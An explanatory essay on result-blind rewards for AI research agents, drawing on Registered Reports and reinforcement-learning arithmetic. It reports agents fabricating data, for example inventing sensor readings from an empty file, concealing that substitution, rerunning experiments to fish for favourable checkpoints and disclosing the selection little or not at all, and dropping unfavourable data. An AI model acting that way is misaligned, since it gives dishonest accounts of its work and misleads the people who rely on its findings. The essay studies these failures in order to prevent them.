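# Result-blind rewards and learning which hypotheses are worth testing

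## Research agents, rewards and result-blind review

A research agent is an AI system that chooses or receives a question, designs and runs experiments, and writes up what it found. Developers train such systems with rewards, which are numerical scores used to make some kinds of behaviour more frequent. If more impressive findings earn higher scores, an agent can raise its score by inventing or exaggerating findings. A result-blind reward removes that incentive because it ignores how the experiment came out, though it may score the question, the design and the honesty of the report. Several hundred journals do something similar for human scientists by accepting some articles before the results exist. With result-blind rewards, however, an agent may learn little about which hypotheses are worth testing, because it gets the same reward whatever it finds.

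### From question to report

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as a research agent if a large language model drives it through at least one stage of research and the system, not a person, selects the next action within that stage. The most ambitious systems cover every stage from idea to manuscript. Most of them run the same loop, in which the model writes out its reasoning, issues an action such as running a script or opening a file, reads the result, and repeats until it submits a report or stops without one.

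AI agents can now produce research papers quickly and cheaply. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) cites an automated system called FARS that finished 100 papers in 228 hours in February 2026, without human intervention and at an average cost of $1,040 per paper. Checking such work is harder. Of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with their code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution logs that would let an outsider reproduce a run.

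### How a reward changes behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts. Research is harder to score than games or mathematics. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do it, either taking the score from an existing benchmark or having a language model judge the work afterwards.

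A judge scored the work of Faraday, an agent that learned by replicating published results. For each of its 242 training tasks, Faraday received a paper with one results figure blacked out, an hour, and part of one graphics processor. The judge inspected the code, the logs and the original figure, then averaged five scores: likeness to the original figure, support for the paper's claim, fidelity of the experiment, use of the computing budget, and scientific integrity. The first two scores depend on what the experiment found. This works for replication, where a published answer exists, but in new research the judge has no original figure to compare with.

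The training step is simple arithmetic. Falck and colleagues adapted a method called group relative policy optimization, which in its standard form gives attempt *i* the weight

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r)

where r_i is the reward for that attempt, and the mean and standard deviation run over all attempts at the same task. Attempts with a positive weight become more probable, those with a negative weight less.

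Suppose a model makes eight attempts to study a drug that has no effect, and the reward is 1 for reporting an effect and 0 for reporting none. Six attempts honestly report a null result, a finding that does not support the hypothesis. One gets a positive result by chance, and one invents its data. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the lucky attempt and the fraudulent one both receive a weight of +1.73, while each honest null report receives −0.58. Over many rounds, training strengthens the invention of data, because the model can repeat it at will but cannot repeat the luck. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats its purpose.

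### Fabrication, selection and overclaiming

Inventing data is the crudest way to earn a reward for findings. Yang and colleagues built SciIntegrity-Bench to measure how often agents resort to such misconduct when they cannot complete a task honestly. It has 33 scenarios, three for each of 11 kinds of trap. In one, the data file has column headings but no data. The correct response is to stop and explain why. Seven language models each attempted every scenario, for a total of 231 runs. The researchers checked the reports and logs against checklists they had written beforehand.

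They found explicit misconduct in 36 runs, or 15.6%. Including runs they labelled "Flawed", where the method was unsound but fell short of misconduct, the share was 34.2%. The models differed widely. Claude 4.6 Sonnet committed misconduct in one of 33 scenarios and Kimi 2.5 Pro in 12. Results also varied by trap. No model peeked at a test set or hid an unfavourable metric, but a third of the runs with missing data ended in misconduct. In one of these, Claude opened a file that contained only headings, reported 2,400 rows of sensor readings, and drew up a maintenance schedule for machines that were not in the data.

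Yang and colleagues also reran the missing-data scenarios without the instructions that had forbidden the agent to stop, ask for clarification or report failure. Runs with fabrication that the agent's report did not disclose fell from 13 of 63 (20.6%) to 2 of 63 (3.2%), but the number listed as completed with synthetic data barely changed, from 36 to 35. Pressure to deliver seems to have mainly affected whether agents admitted the substitution. Yang and colleagues also write that every model made up data in all three of these scenarios, but their table shows that at most 17 of 21 runs did so in the first round. Three scenarios per trap is a small sample, all seven models now have successors, and the pressure came from a prompt, not from a training reward.

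Selective reporting is harder to catch, because every number can be genuine. If a hypothesis is false and an agent runs *n* independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one positive result is 1 − 0.95^*n*, which is 64% for 20 tests and over 99% for 100. Agents can also report benchmark scores selectively. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that a single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run chosen. An agent that reports its best run can therefore show an apparent improvement of two or three points even if its method has no effect.

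A research agent's finished report may not show that the agent tried many analyses before choosing one. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave each agent a short prompt that stated a prior belief about the answer, then had it fit 100 statistical models to a dataset and choose one to report. The reported conclusions leaned towards the stated beliefs, even when the researchers had shuffled the data to remove any real relationship. AI reviewers who saw only a summary of the chosen analysis passed 86% of the 160 reports. Each full search took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

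The research group Epoch AI found the practice in machine-learning research itself with a test called InnovationEval. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique that would beat a strong baseline. When progress stalled, both agents launched near-identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. Their transcripts show that they recognised this effect; Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. The agents submitted their best result for each dataset and disclosed the selection in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluators removed the effect of selection. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) classes this as selective reporting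 rather than invention. Owen and Bye say the behaviour is probably reward hacking, but they leave open how far it reflects intent, confusion or incoherence.

Some wrong numbers have causes other than a search for favorable results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numerical claims by hand in papers that agents wrote for another benchmark, Into the Unknown. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A check for invented numbers would miss most of these errors.

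Users can explicitly ask an agent to select favourable results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes product experimenters at a company who wanted positive results. In some sessions, the agent went along with them and recommended dropping the data from unfavourable days.

An agent can report its estimates correctly and still overclaim by drawing too strong a conclusion from them, even without false data or a hidden search. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), a prompt that stated the expected answer barely changed two coding agents' estimates, but it reversed one agent's verdict on the hypothesis. In one run, that agent disregarded the non-significant test its own specification called for and applied a looser counting rule instead.

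### Preregistration and Registered Reports

Human scientists faced these problems first, and their main remedy was to commit to decisions earlier. Preregistration means recording the hypothesis, design and analysis before seeing the data, so that readers can tell a planned test from one picked from many for its result. Leading medical journals have required registration of clinical trials since 2005. Registration alone leaves much of the incentive to find positive results, because a journal can still reject a preregistered study for finding no effect.

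The Registered Report, which psychology and neuroscience journals introduced in 2013, goes further by having the journal decide, before the results are known, whether to publish. Peer review happens in two stages. A proposal that passes the first receives "in-principle acceptance", which means the journal commits to publishing the article whether or not the data support the hypothesis, provided the authors follow the approved protocol and interpret the results in line with the evidence.

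| | Stage 1, before the study | Stage 2, after the study |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers see | Question, theory, hypotheses, methods, analysis plan, any pilot data | The approved protocol, the results and the discussion |
| Reviewers judge | Whether the question is valid and the design can answer it | Whether the authors kept to the protocol and the evidence justifies the conclusions |
| Grounds they may not use | The results, which do not exist yet | An unwelcome result, or new doubts about the theory, hypotheses or methods |
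| Counterpart in an agent's reward | A score for the proposal, fixed before the experiment | A score for adherence to the plan and accuracy of the report |

Authors may add analyses they thought of after seeing the data, as long as they label them exploratory. Null results are far more common in this format than in ordinary articles.

Result-blind review does not transfer exactly to agents. For a human author, in-principle acceptance removes one payoff that depends on results but leaves others, such as citations, grants and reputation. A developer who trains an agent on the two scores in the bottom row can remove all such payoffs from that stage of training. Timing also matters. Some journals hide the results from reviewers after the authors already have them. This cannot stop authors from trying many analyses or rewriting the hypothesis to fit the data, and an agent that runs its experiment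 before proposing it would have the same freedom.

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose requiring AI scientists to register each hypothesis in a structured, machine-readable repository before any simulation or automated laboratory test begins. Registration is extra work for a human team, but an agent can do it with one automatic call in the experimental pipeline. Bisht and colleagues argue that bypassing it would then be deliberate. The repository would also preserve failed hypotheses, which journals seldom publish, so later systems could learn from them.

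A registry entry proves when someone filed a plan, but not that nobody had already run the experiment. This is a serious gap when the experiment takes little compute. For studies that use language models as their instrument, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers settle the procedure on current models, then commit to running the confirmatory analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. They cannot have already tried the analysis on that model because it did not exist when they committed. However, on four of the six models released after the paper's own preregistration, at least one manipulated configuration succeeded. For agents in general, the registry would also need complete logs of what ran and when.

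### Two versions of a result-blind reward

A result-dependent reward changes with what the experiment found or with what the agent reported it to have found. To test whether a reward is result-blind, hold the agent's conduct fixed and swap the outcome. For a question *q*, a design *d* and a truthful report *s*(*y*) of the outcome *y*, a result-blind reward *R* satisfies

R(q, d, y, s(y)) = R(q, d, y′, s(y′))

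for any two outcomes *y* and *y′*. The judge may look at the results, and has to if it is to check the report against the logs. It may not pay more for a welcome outcome than for an unwelcome one.

Two different rewards meet this condition. The first, R₁ = D + H, scores only design and reporting, where D is the quality of the design and H covers adherence to the plan and accuracy of the report. The second, R₂ = D + H + V, adds a score V that a person or a model gives the question before the experiment runs. Stage 1 of a Registered Report resembles the second, since reviewers consider the question along with the methods.

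The difference matters because of scientific taste, the ability to judge, before doing the work, which questions and hypotheses are worth testing, and to propose such questions and hypotheses. Competent execution does not guarantee it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents completed all the engineering unaided but made little progress on the questions, and one of their failings was poor judgement about what counts as publishable research. Bisht and colleagues regard choosing a problem as different in kind from solving one, because it involves weighing theoretical significance, feasibility, the needs of a field and limited resources in ways that are hard to specify formally. Their running example is the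 search for solid electrolytes, the materials that carry ions in solid-state batteries. Software can now generate candidate materials to meet almost any stated property, but a scientist still has to decide which property is limiting the field's progress.

Suppose two agents receive the same open brief on solid electrolytes. One tests whether a thicker sample of the same material has a higher resistance, which is already textbook knowledge. The other tests whether a promising type of cell is limited by the boundary between electrolyte and electrode rather than by the electrolyte itself. Both design their experiments well, keep to their plans and report accurately, so each gets the full mark of 1 for D and 1 for H. Under R₁ both receive 2. If they are two attempts by one model in training, both have a weight of zero in the formula above, so the comparison does not train the model to choose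 the better question. With advance ratings of 0.1 and 0.9, R₂ gives them 2.1 and 2.9. The difference comes entirely from the rater's opinion of the two questions, formed before either experiment was run.

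## What a result-blind reward can teach about choosing hypotheses

How much an agent loses when its reward ignores the choice of question depends on how far studies differ in worth. For a hypothesis *h*, let *p* be the probability that it is true, *t* the value of the study if it is true, *f* the value if it is false, and *c* the cost. The expected net value of the study is

W(h) = p·t + (1 − p)·f − c

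The model assumes that the experiment gives the right answer. An agent with good scientific taste proposes hypotheses with a high W. A reward can teach this only if it varies across hypotheses roughly as W does.

### How training changes the choice

Let π(h) be the probability that the agent chooses hypothesis *h*. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) belongs to a family called policy-gradient methods, which adjust a model's parameters in the direction

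∇J = E[R · ∇log π(h)]

Here J is the average reward, R is the reward for one attempt, E is the average over attempts, and ∇log π(h) is the change in the parameters that makes choosing *h* more probable. Han and Hu (2026) give the general formula for language models in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. That formula covers everything the model writes, but only the part that concerns the choice of hypothesis matters here.

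The formula is easier to read for a simplified agent that keeps one adjustable number *z* for each hypothesis and chooses with probability proportional to e^*z*. Its update is

change in z(h) ∝ π(h) · (r(h) − r̄)

where r(h) is the average reward that follows from choosing *h*, and r̄ is the average over all the agent's choices. As before, choices that earn more than the average become more frequent.

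Now let the reward be D + H, the marks for design and for honest reporting, which does not include *p*, *t* or *f*. If the agent can earn the same marks on every hypothesis, r(h) equals r̄ for all of them and every update is zero. Probabilities must sum to one, so giving every hypothesis the same reward, however large, leaves them unchanged. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) credits this result to Williams, who showed in 1992 that subtracting any constant from the reward leaves the average update unchanged.

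Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result in *Probe with Participation Trophies* for models that answer mathematics problems. If a coin flip sets each reward, the reward carries no information about which answers are correct, so a different answer key would produce the same training run. By the same reasoning, a result-blind reward would move a research agent's choices in the same way whichever hypotheses were true, provided that no result was harder to report than another.

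In practice the marks will differ between hypotheses, because some studies are easier to design and write up. Suppose a routine survey earns an average of 1.9 out of 2 and a study with a new instrument earns 1.6, because more can go wrong. An agent that at first proposes each equally often averages 1.75, so the update is +0.075 for the survey and −0.075 for the instrument. Training continues in that direction until the agent nearly always proposes surveys. Training also favors cheap studies if developers subtract computing costs from the reward, or if a fixed budget lets the agent complete more of them.

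Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes small differences in ease count for much more. If seven attempts earn 2.00 and an eighth, on a harder question, earns 1.98, the eighth receives a weight of −2.65. It would receive the same weight if it had earned nothing. Han and Hu describe a variant, Dr. GRPO, that subtracts the mean without this division, so small differences stay small.

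### What happens to the taste an agent already has

A flat reward does not erase preferences that the model brought to training. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, known as a KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures the distance. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that training then aims for:

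π*(h) ∝ π₀(h) · exp(R(h)/β)

where π₀ is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty. If R is the same for every hypothesis, the exponential cancels and π* equals π₀. The agent ends up with the taste it had at the start, which for a language model comes largely from what people have written about research.

Without the penalty, training results depart further from the formula. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied GRPO with coin-flip rewards. The weights average zero, so a first-order calculation predicts that the model's answers will stay as varied as before, but they became less varied. The paper attributes this to clipping, which caps how far one update can change the probability of a word. A judge that marks designs and reports with some random error could similarly make a research agent concentrate on the kinds of question it already proposes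 most often, without any evidence that they are better.

Honesty training could also narrow an agent's choices. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that for the simplified agent above, the ratio between two probabilities changes at the rate

d/dt log(π(i)/π(j)) = π(i)·a(i) − π(j)·a(j)

where a(i) is the reward for option *i* minus the current average. Suppose two kinds of honest study earn the same marks and fabricated studies earn less. While fabrication still occurs, both honest options have the same positive *a*, and the one the agent already chooses more often grows faster. Sinha and colleagues conclude that a policy will inevitably collapse onto one option even when rewards are equal. Their equation does not support this in full, because once only the equally paid options remain, every *a* is zero and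 the drift stops. In their experiment on a grid with several equally good peaks, however, GRPO put most of its probability on a single one. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, report a similar concentration on one way of solving each problem when they trained models on mathematics.

Training with an uninformative reward can still improve performance if the model has unused ability. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised one Qwen model's accuracy on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test, since it could complete 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of each.

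Mao and colleagues avoided that problem by generating new arithmetic questions. They trained saved versions of OLMo-2 from different stages of its development. For the version from the end of general pretraining, random rewards added an average of 4.3 points and correct rewards 79.5. A version saved slightly later, after some training on more specialised text, gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards, but only four of its eight runs produced large gains. At other late stages, the average effect of random rewards varied, and the worst was a loss of 11.8 points. Result-blind training might similarly bring out good judgement that a model already has. However, these experiments used problems with known answers rather than the choice of research questions, and even then the gains were erratic.

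### Three studies under four rewards

An invented example with three medical studies of equal cost shows how the choice of reward matters. Study A tests whether an approved drug works as well in the evening as in the morning. The probability that it does is 0.9, and the study is worth 1 if so and 0 if not. Study B tests whether a cheap existing drug slows a common disease. The probability is 0.3, and the study is worth 10 if the drug works and 1 if it doesn't, because a negative result saves others from testing it. Study C tests whether a particular diet cures the disease. The probability is 0.02, and the study is worth 20 if the diet works and 0 if it doesn't. Before costs, the expected values are 0.9 for A, 3.7 for B and 0.4 for C.

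| Reward | A | B | C | What training favours | Expected true value per study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and reporting only | 2 | 2 | 2 | No study over another | 1.67 if all three are equally likely |
| Advance rating by a judge who believes C has p = 0.25 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 5.0 | C | 0.4 |
| One point for each honestly reported positive result | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.02 | A | 0.9 |
| Verified value | 0.9 | 3.7 | 0.4 | B | 3.7 |

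The second row leaves out the marks for design and reporting, which are equal here and would not change the ranking. The judge is right about A and B and wrong about C. An agent trained on these ratings learns to propose C, although 98% of such studies will fail. The failures do not correct the agent, because the judge gives the rating before the experiment and the agent keeps the reward whatever happens. In this example, an agent that picks at random produces over four times as much value as the trained agent.

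However, advance ratings do not need to be accurate to be useful. The judge would still prefer B as long as it put the chance of C below 18.5%, nine times the true figure. Inaccurate ratings become more dangerous when an agent can propose thousands of hypotheses, because training then favours those the judge overrates most.

Current language models would need help to serve as such judges. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) tested ten of them on 300 articles from six disciplines. Without tools, three Qwen models and Claude Fable 5 scored roughly 20 to 33, a grade of E on the benchmark. Structured tools raised their scores to between 47 and 52, a D. Models trained specifically to judge proposals may do better.

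Rewarding positive results leads the agent to choose A even though every report in the example is honest and an audit would find nothing wrong with its work. The agent would confirm things that most people already believe, because its expected reward would be higher for a 90% chance of a minor reassurance than for a 30% chance of a useful treatment.

Rewarding verified value leads to the right study, though only part of that value can be verified. A replication can show whether the drug works, but someone still has to decide that a working treatment is worth 10 and a negative answer 1. If the judge had overestimated the diet's benefit rather than its chance of working, no number of verified results would reveal the mistake.

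### How many results it takes

Verified results are also noisy. Study B earns a reward of 10 or 1, with a standard deviation of 4.1, and its average reward exceeds A's by 2.8. A common rule of thumb treats a gap as real when it is at least twice the standard error. After *n* studies like B, the standard error is 4.1/√n, so the gap meets this threshold after about nine. These must be different studies, since repeating one would only give the same answer. A learner that knew the possible rewards in advance would not need any of these studies, because B's reward is never below 1 and A's is never above 1. An agent in training has to infer this from the rewards it receives.

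Study C succeeds once in 50 runs on average, so a series of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no success. The agent needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The rarity of success does little harm when C is a poor choice. But suppose a cure were worth 500 instead of 20. C would then have an expected value of 10, the highest of the three, yet most groups of eight attempts would still contain only failures. An agent that learned only from verified results would probably abandon C before its first success. An advance rating from someone who understands the stakes may therefore be a better guide to rare and very valuable discoveries than a short record of results.

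### Three meanings of "worth testing"

When people call a hypothesis worth testing, they often combine three qualities that the example separates: being likely to be true, being important if true, and being informative whichever way the test comes out. Study A's hypothesis is the most likely to be true, C's is the most important if true, and B's is the most informative, in the sense that its test result is the hardest to predict. Information theory measures this unpredictability in bits, and a decisive test yields on average 0.47 bits for A, 0.88 for B and 0.14 for C.

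Researchers who try to train taste have to choose among these qualities. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), for example, defines taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and measures impact by citations, which are closest to importance. Citations do not measure how probable the finding looked beforehand or how valuable a negative result would have been.

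Decision theorists combine probability, importance and informativeness in a quantity called the value of information. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2019), in *Value of Information*, trace the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer and define it as the expected reduction in loss from new data. Written in terms of gains, the expected value of a study with result *y* is

EVSI = E_y[max_d E(U(d) | y)] − max_d E(U(d))

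where *d* is a decision that someone has to make and U(d) is its payoff. The first term is the expected payoff from making the best decision after seeing the result. The second is the payoff from the best decision without it. EVSI stands for expected value of sample information, and subtracting the cost of the study gives its expected net benefit.

In the simplest case, a doctor decides whether to prescribe a treatment that brings a gain G if it works and a loss L if it does not. Not prescribing brings 0. A doctor who would otherwise not prescribe benefits from a decisive study only when the treatment works, so the study is worth p·G. A doctor who would otherwise prescribe benefits only when it does not work, so the study is worth (1 − p)·L. A rational doctor prescribes when p·G is the larger of the two amounts, so the value of the study is always the smaller:

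EVSI = min(p·G, (1 − p)·L)

With gains and losses of 1, testing a hypothesis that has an even chance of being true has a value of 0.5. At a probability of 0.9 the value is 0.1, and at 0.99 it is 0.01. A reward of one point for each true hypothesis gives an average of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 points for the same studies. Above an even chance, the reward rises as the value of the study falls, so rewarding only truth leads an agent towards hypotheses that hardly need testing.

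Study A illustrates the effect, because the example gave it a full point if the drug works in the evening. If doctors would recommend evening doses anyway, only a negative result could change what they do, and with equal stakes the study is worth 0.1 instead of 0.9. When a study informs a single yes-or-no decision, only one of its two results can change that decision. A study like B is useful whichever result it gets, because several people depend on the answer. Clinics that do not yet prescribe the drug would start if it worked, and a laboratory developing a stronger version would stop if it did not.

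Many studies measure a quantity instead of testing a claim. Jackson and colleagues applied the method to estimates of HIV prevalence, valuing new data by how much they are expected to reduce an estimate's uncertainty, measured by its variance. In simple cases this reduction depends only on the design. If the prior variance is 4, each observation has a noise variance of 16 and all errors follow a normal distribution, twelve observations reduce the variance to 1 whatever their values. A result-blind reward could score this reduction exactly. Someone would still have to choose the quantity and say how much precision is worth, as Jackson and colleagues require the decision-maker to do.

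For a hypothesis that may be true or false, a value calculated in advance depends on someone's estimate of *p*, so it is another advance rating. The alternative is to measure how much the result changed opinion. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) did this in *AUTODISCOVERY* with a language model that searched datasets for hypotheses. They asked the model repeatedly whether a hypothesis was true, before and after showing it the results, and turned the counts of "true" into probability distributions. If the model answered "true" eight times out of ten before the test and once out of ten afterwards, its average belief would fall from 0.75 to 0.45. The search earned a point whenever the average crossed 0.5.

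For an observer with accurate beliefs and a decisive test, the chance of such a reversal is 0.1 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.02 for C. Each figure is also the value of information when gains and losses are both 1. A mistaken belief that C had a 25% chance would not increase the expected reward for testing C, because the point depends on what the test shows.

Agarwal and colleagues compared this reward, based on belief change, with asking the model whether a hypothesis was interesting or useful. People with graduate training in science or engineering found 67% of the hypotheses surprising when the search used belief change, 15% when it used interestingness and 21% when it used utility. Asking about surprise favours a reward designed to find surprises. When the same kind of judges rated how interesting or useful the hypotheses were, all the rewards did about equally well.

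A reward for changed beliefs depends on the results, so it brings back the incentive to fabricate them. An agent that can write its own results can make any of them surprising. The reward also depends on what the model believed at the start, so the agent can earn it by discovering something specialists already knew.

### Observing results without being paid for them

The strongest objection to this argument is that an agent with a result-blind reward still sees its results and can learn from them, as a scientist on a fixed salary learns from failed experiments. Within a run, the agent can drop a line of work after a failed pilot. It can also keep notes for later runs, and developers can train it on records of past experiments.

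Experiments support the claim that agents can learn this way. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models propose ways to speed up the training of a small model, then ran the proposals automatically. They put earlier ideas and their scores into the next prompt but did not change the models' weights. After ten rounds, the best recipe reached the target in 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 for the starting code. In a comparison using GPT-5, the search also clearly beat sampling the same number of ideas without feedback. Rewarding measured performance directly worked less well in one respect, since it improved the average idea but not the best one.

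Training on records of past results can give a model similar knowledge. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes models with eight billion parameters that learned from pairs of research ideas whose results were already known. The trained models were more accurate than much larger frontier models at predicting which of two new ideas would perform better. Neither method requires giving the agent a higher reward when its own result is positive.

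These methods provide a better estimate of *p*, and sometimes of how large an effect will be, but they do not by themselves give the agent a reason to use the estimate when choosing a hypothesis. Suppose an agent has learned the exact probabilities and values of A, B and C. Under a reward for design and reporting alone, each study still earns 2, and the update to the agent's choice is still zero. The agent may use its knowledge to avoid designs that will fail, because that raises its marks, but it gains nothing by proposing B rather than A or C.

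In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the models were instructed to use the results. The search program selected ideas that had beaten the baseline, and the prompt asked for new variants that combined their strengths. Developers can give a research agent similar instructions. The formula for training with a KL penalty suggests that this could work, because an agent trained with a flat reward keeps its original tendency to follow instructions and respond to evidence in the prompt. An agent that sees a record of failed diet studies may well turn to something else.

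Training can easily reverse that tendency when some studies are easier to report. Suppose the starting model, after reading the records, chooses B three times as often as A. If A earns 0.2 more in marks and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of choosing A by e², or about 7.4. The trained agent then chooses A about two and a half times as often as B, although it has the same records and may understand them just as well.

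Rewarding the agent for accurate forecasts does not solve the problem if the agent also chooses what to forecast. Under a standard scoring rule, the average penalty for an honest forecast equals the unpredictability of the result. This is lowest for C, so the agent maximizes its reward by choosing C and predicting failure. Forecasting rewards are therefore safer when someone else picks the questions.

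Past results can give the agent a reason to choose well if whoever rates its next proposal sees them. Suppose the judge who gave C a 25% chance holds that opinion about as firmly as if it were based on four earlier studies, one of them successful. After two failures, the estimate falls to one in six, C is worth 3.3 to the judge, and the judge rates B above C. If the opinion is as firm as one based on twenty studies, it takes eight failures for B to overtake C. The reward for each new study can still be independent of that study's own result. But an agent that expects to propose more diet studies now has a reason to report that the earlier ones succeeded, so the judge needs verified results, not just the agent's own reports.

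## How people and agents choose questions when results do not count

Journals accept Registered Reports before the results exist, so these articles show what researchers test when a null result cannot prevent publication. Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the 71 Registered Reports that had appeared in psychology by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles that tested hypotheses. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles but in only 44% of the Registered Reports.

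### Less bias or riskier hypotheses

Ordinary articles may exaggerate how often hypotheses succeed, because some authors try several analyses until one works and others never submit their null results. A Registered Report removes the motive for both. Scheel and colleagues consider this a plausible cause of the gap in success rates between the two formats. But authors who know that a journal will publish their study whatever the result may also test hypotheses that are less likely to be true. Some Registered Reports are also replications, which may retest findings that people already doubted.

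The two explanations have different consequences for a research agent. If a result-blind reward only reduces bias, it changes what the agent reports but not what it studies. If it also leads the agent to test riskier hypotheses, it changes both, which could be an improvement because some unlikely hypotheses are worth testing.

A simple calculation limits how much riskier hypotheses can explain. Suppose that tests detect a real effect 90% of the time and find one that does not exist 5% of the time. If a share *p* of the hypotheses is true, honest studies get positive results at the rate

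0.9·p + 0.05·(1 − p)

This gives the Registered Reports' 44% if *p* is 0.46. No value of *p* gives the ordinary articles' 96%, because honest tests would miss a tenth of the effects even if every hypothesis were true. On these assumptions, bias must account for at least 6 of the 52 percentage points between the formats, and it could account for all of them. If researchers writing ordinary articles tested equally risky hypotheses, but null results were published at a thirtieth of the rate of positive ones, 96% of published results would be positive.

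Counting replications makes little difference to the share of positive results that Scheel and colleagues found in Registered Reports. O’Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, puts that share at between 43% and 50% with or without them.

O'Mahony's thesis also makes a closer comparison, matching each of 170 Registered Reports in psychology, health and related fields with two ordinary articles from the same journal and period. O'Mahony counted every hypothesis, not just the first, because ordinary articles may present their successes first. Of the 510 articles, 381 contained hypotheses.

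| Average share of an article's hypotheses | Registered Reports (140) | Ordinary articles (241) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | 35% | 62% |
| Fully or partly supported | 46% | 78% |
| Not supported | 51% | 17% |

The gap persists when the journal and the period are the same, so neither can be its main cause. But matching on journal and period does not show whether the hypotheses were equally plausible. O'Mahony provides more direct evidence on the choice of question: only about 8% of articles in each format set two competing hypotheses against each other, as authors might do if they wanted a study to be informative whatever it found. This is no sign of a shift towards such questions, although it is based on just 30 articles.

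To separate the explanations, researchers would need to know how probable the hypotheses looked before they were tested. Specialists could estimate this for both formats without seeing the results or knowing each article's format. A randomized trial would be more convincing, but what it measured would depend on when the random assignment took place. If researchers write their proposals first and some are then randomly selected to become Registered Reports, both groups start with hypotheses that are equally plausible on average. Any gap in positive results must then come from bias or from changes that reviewers request. If researchers are assigned to a format before they pick a topic, the groups can also differ in what they choose to study. Subtracting the first gap from the second would give the format's effect on which hypotheses researchers choose.

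In *NSF Science of Science Proposal* (2022), Nosek and colleagues sought funding for a randomized trial of Registered Reports. *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), a survey of existing studies of the format in psychology, still found only limited evidence.

### Ratings of novelty

If a guarantee of publication led authors to choose duller questions, other specialists should be able to tell. Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) named reduced novelty as a possible drawback of Registered Reports and had 353 researchers review 29 of them from psychology and neuroscience alongside 57 ordinary articles. Half of the ordinary articles had the same lead authors as the Registered Reports, and the rest covered similar topics in the same journals at about the same time.

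In *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (Center for Open Science, 2021), each reviewer read one article of each kind, partly blinded and in random order. Reviewers first read the introduction, the preliminary evidence and the methods of the article's last study, then rated the article on eight criteria, including the novelty of the question and its importance whatever the result. They rated it on seven more after reading the results and discussion, and on a final four after reading the title and abstract, including whether the findings would inspire new research.

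Registered Reports had the higher average on all 19 criteria. They scored much higher on the rigour of their methods and analysis and on overall quality. The differences were slight on the novelty of the question and on inspiring new research, with uncertainty ranging from a modest advantage for Registered Reports to a slight advantage for ordinary articles. The study is therefore evidence against a large loss of novelty, but its results are consistent with a small loss, no change or a modest gain.

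It also provides little evidence about which questions authors would choose if nobody judged them. All 29 Registered Reports had already passed reviewers who assessed the importance of the question, and nobody rated the proposals that journals had turned down. The comparison is therefore closer to a reward that includes an advance rating than to one that scores only design and reporting. Authors had also chosen the format themselves. Half of the comparison used the same lead authors, which controls for differences between people, but one person may submit a safe project as a Registered Report and keep a speculative one for ordinary review. The study's two lead authors had both worked at the Center for Open Science, which promotes the format. They called the evidence preliminary because they had not assigned the format at random.

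O'Mahony found few differences in citations between the formats, but within each format, articles with more positive findings tended to be cited more. So a scientist who writes Registered Reports still has a reason to pick hypotheses likely to succeed.

### What reviewers want from a null result

Reviewers who cannot see the results have to decide what a null result would be worth. In 2015, the journal *Comparative Political Studies* invited manuscripts without results for a special issue. Findley, Jensen and colleagues (2016), who edited the issue, report in *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?* that they received 19 submissions, nine of which were plans for studies not yet carried out. One author withdrew, the editors rejected eight submissions without review, and three of the remaining ten were published.

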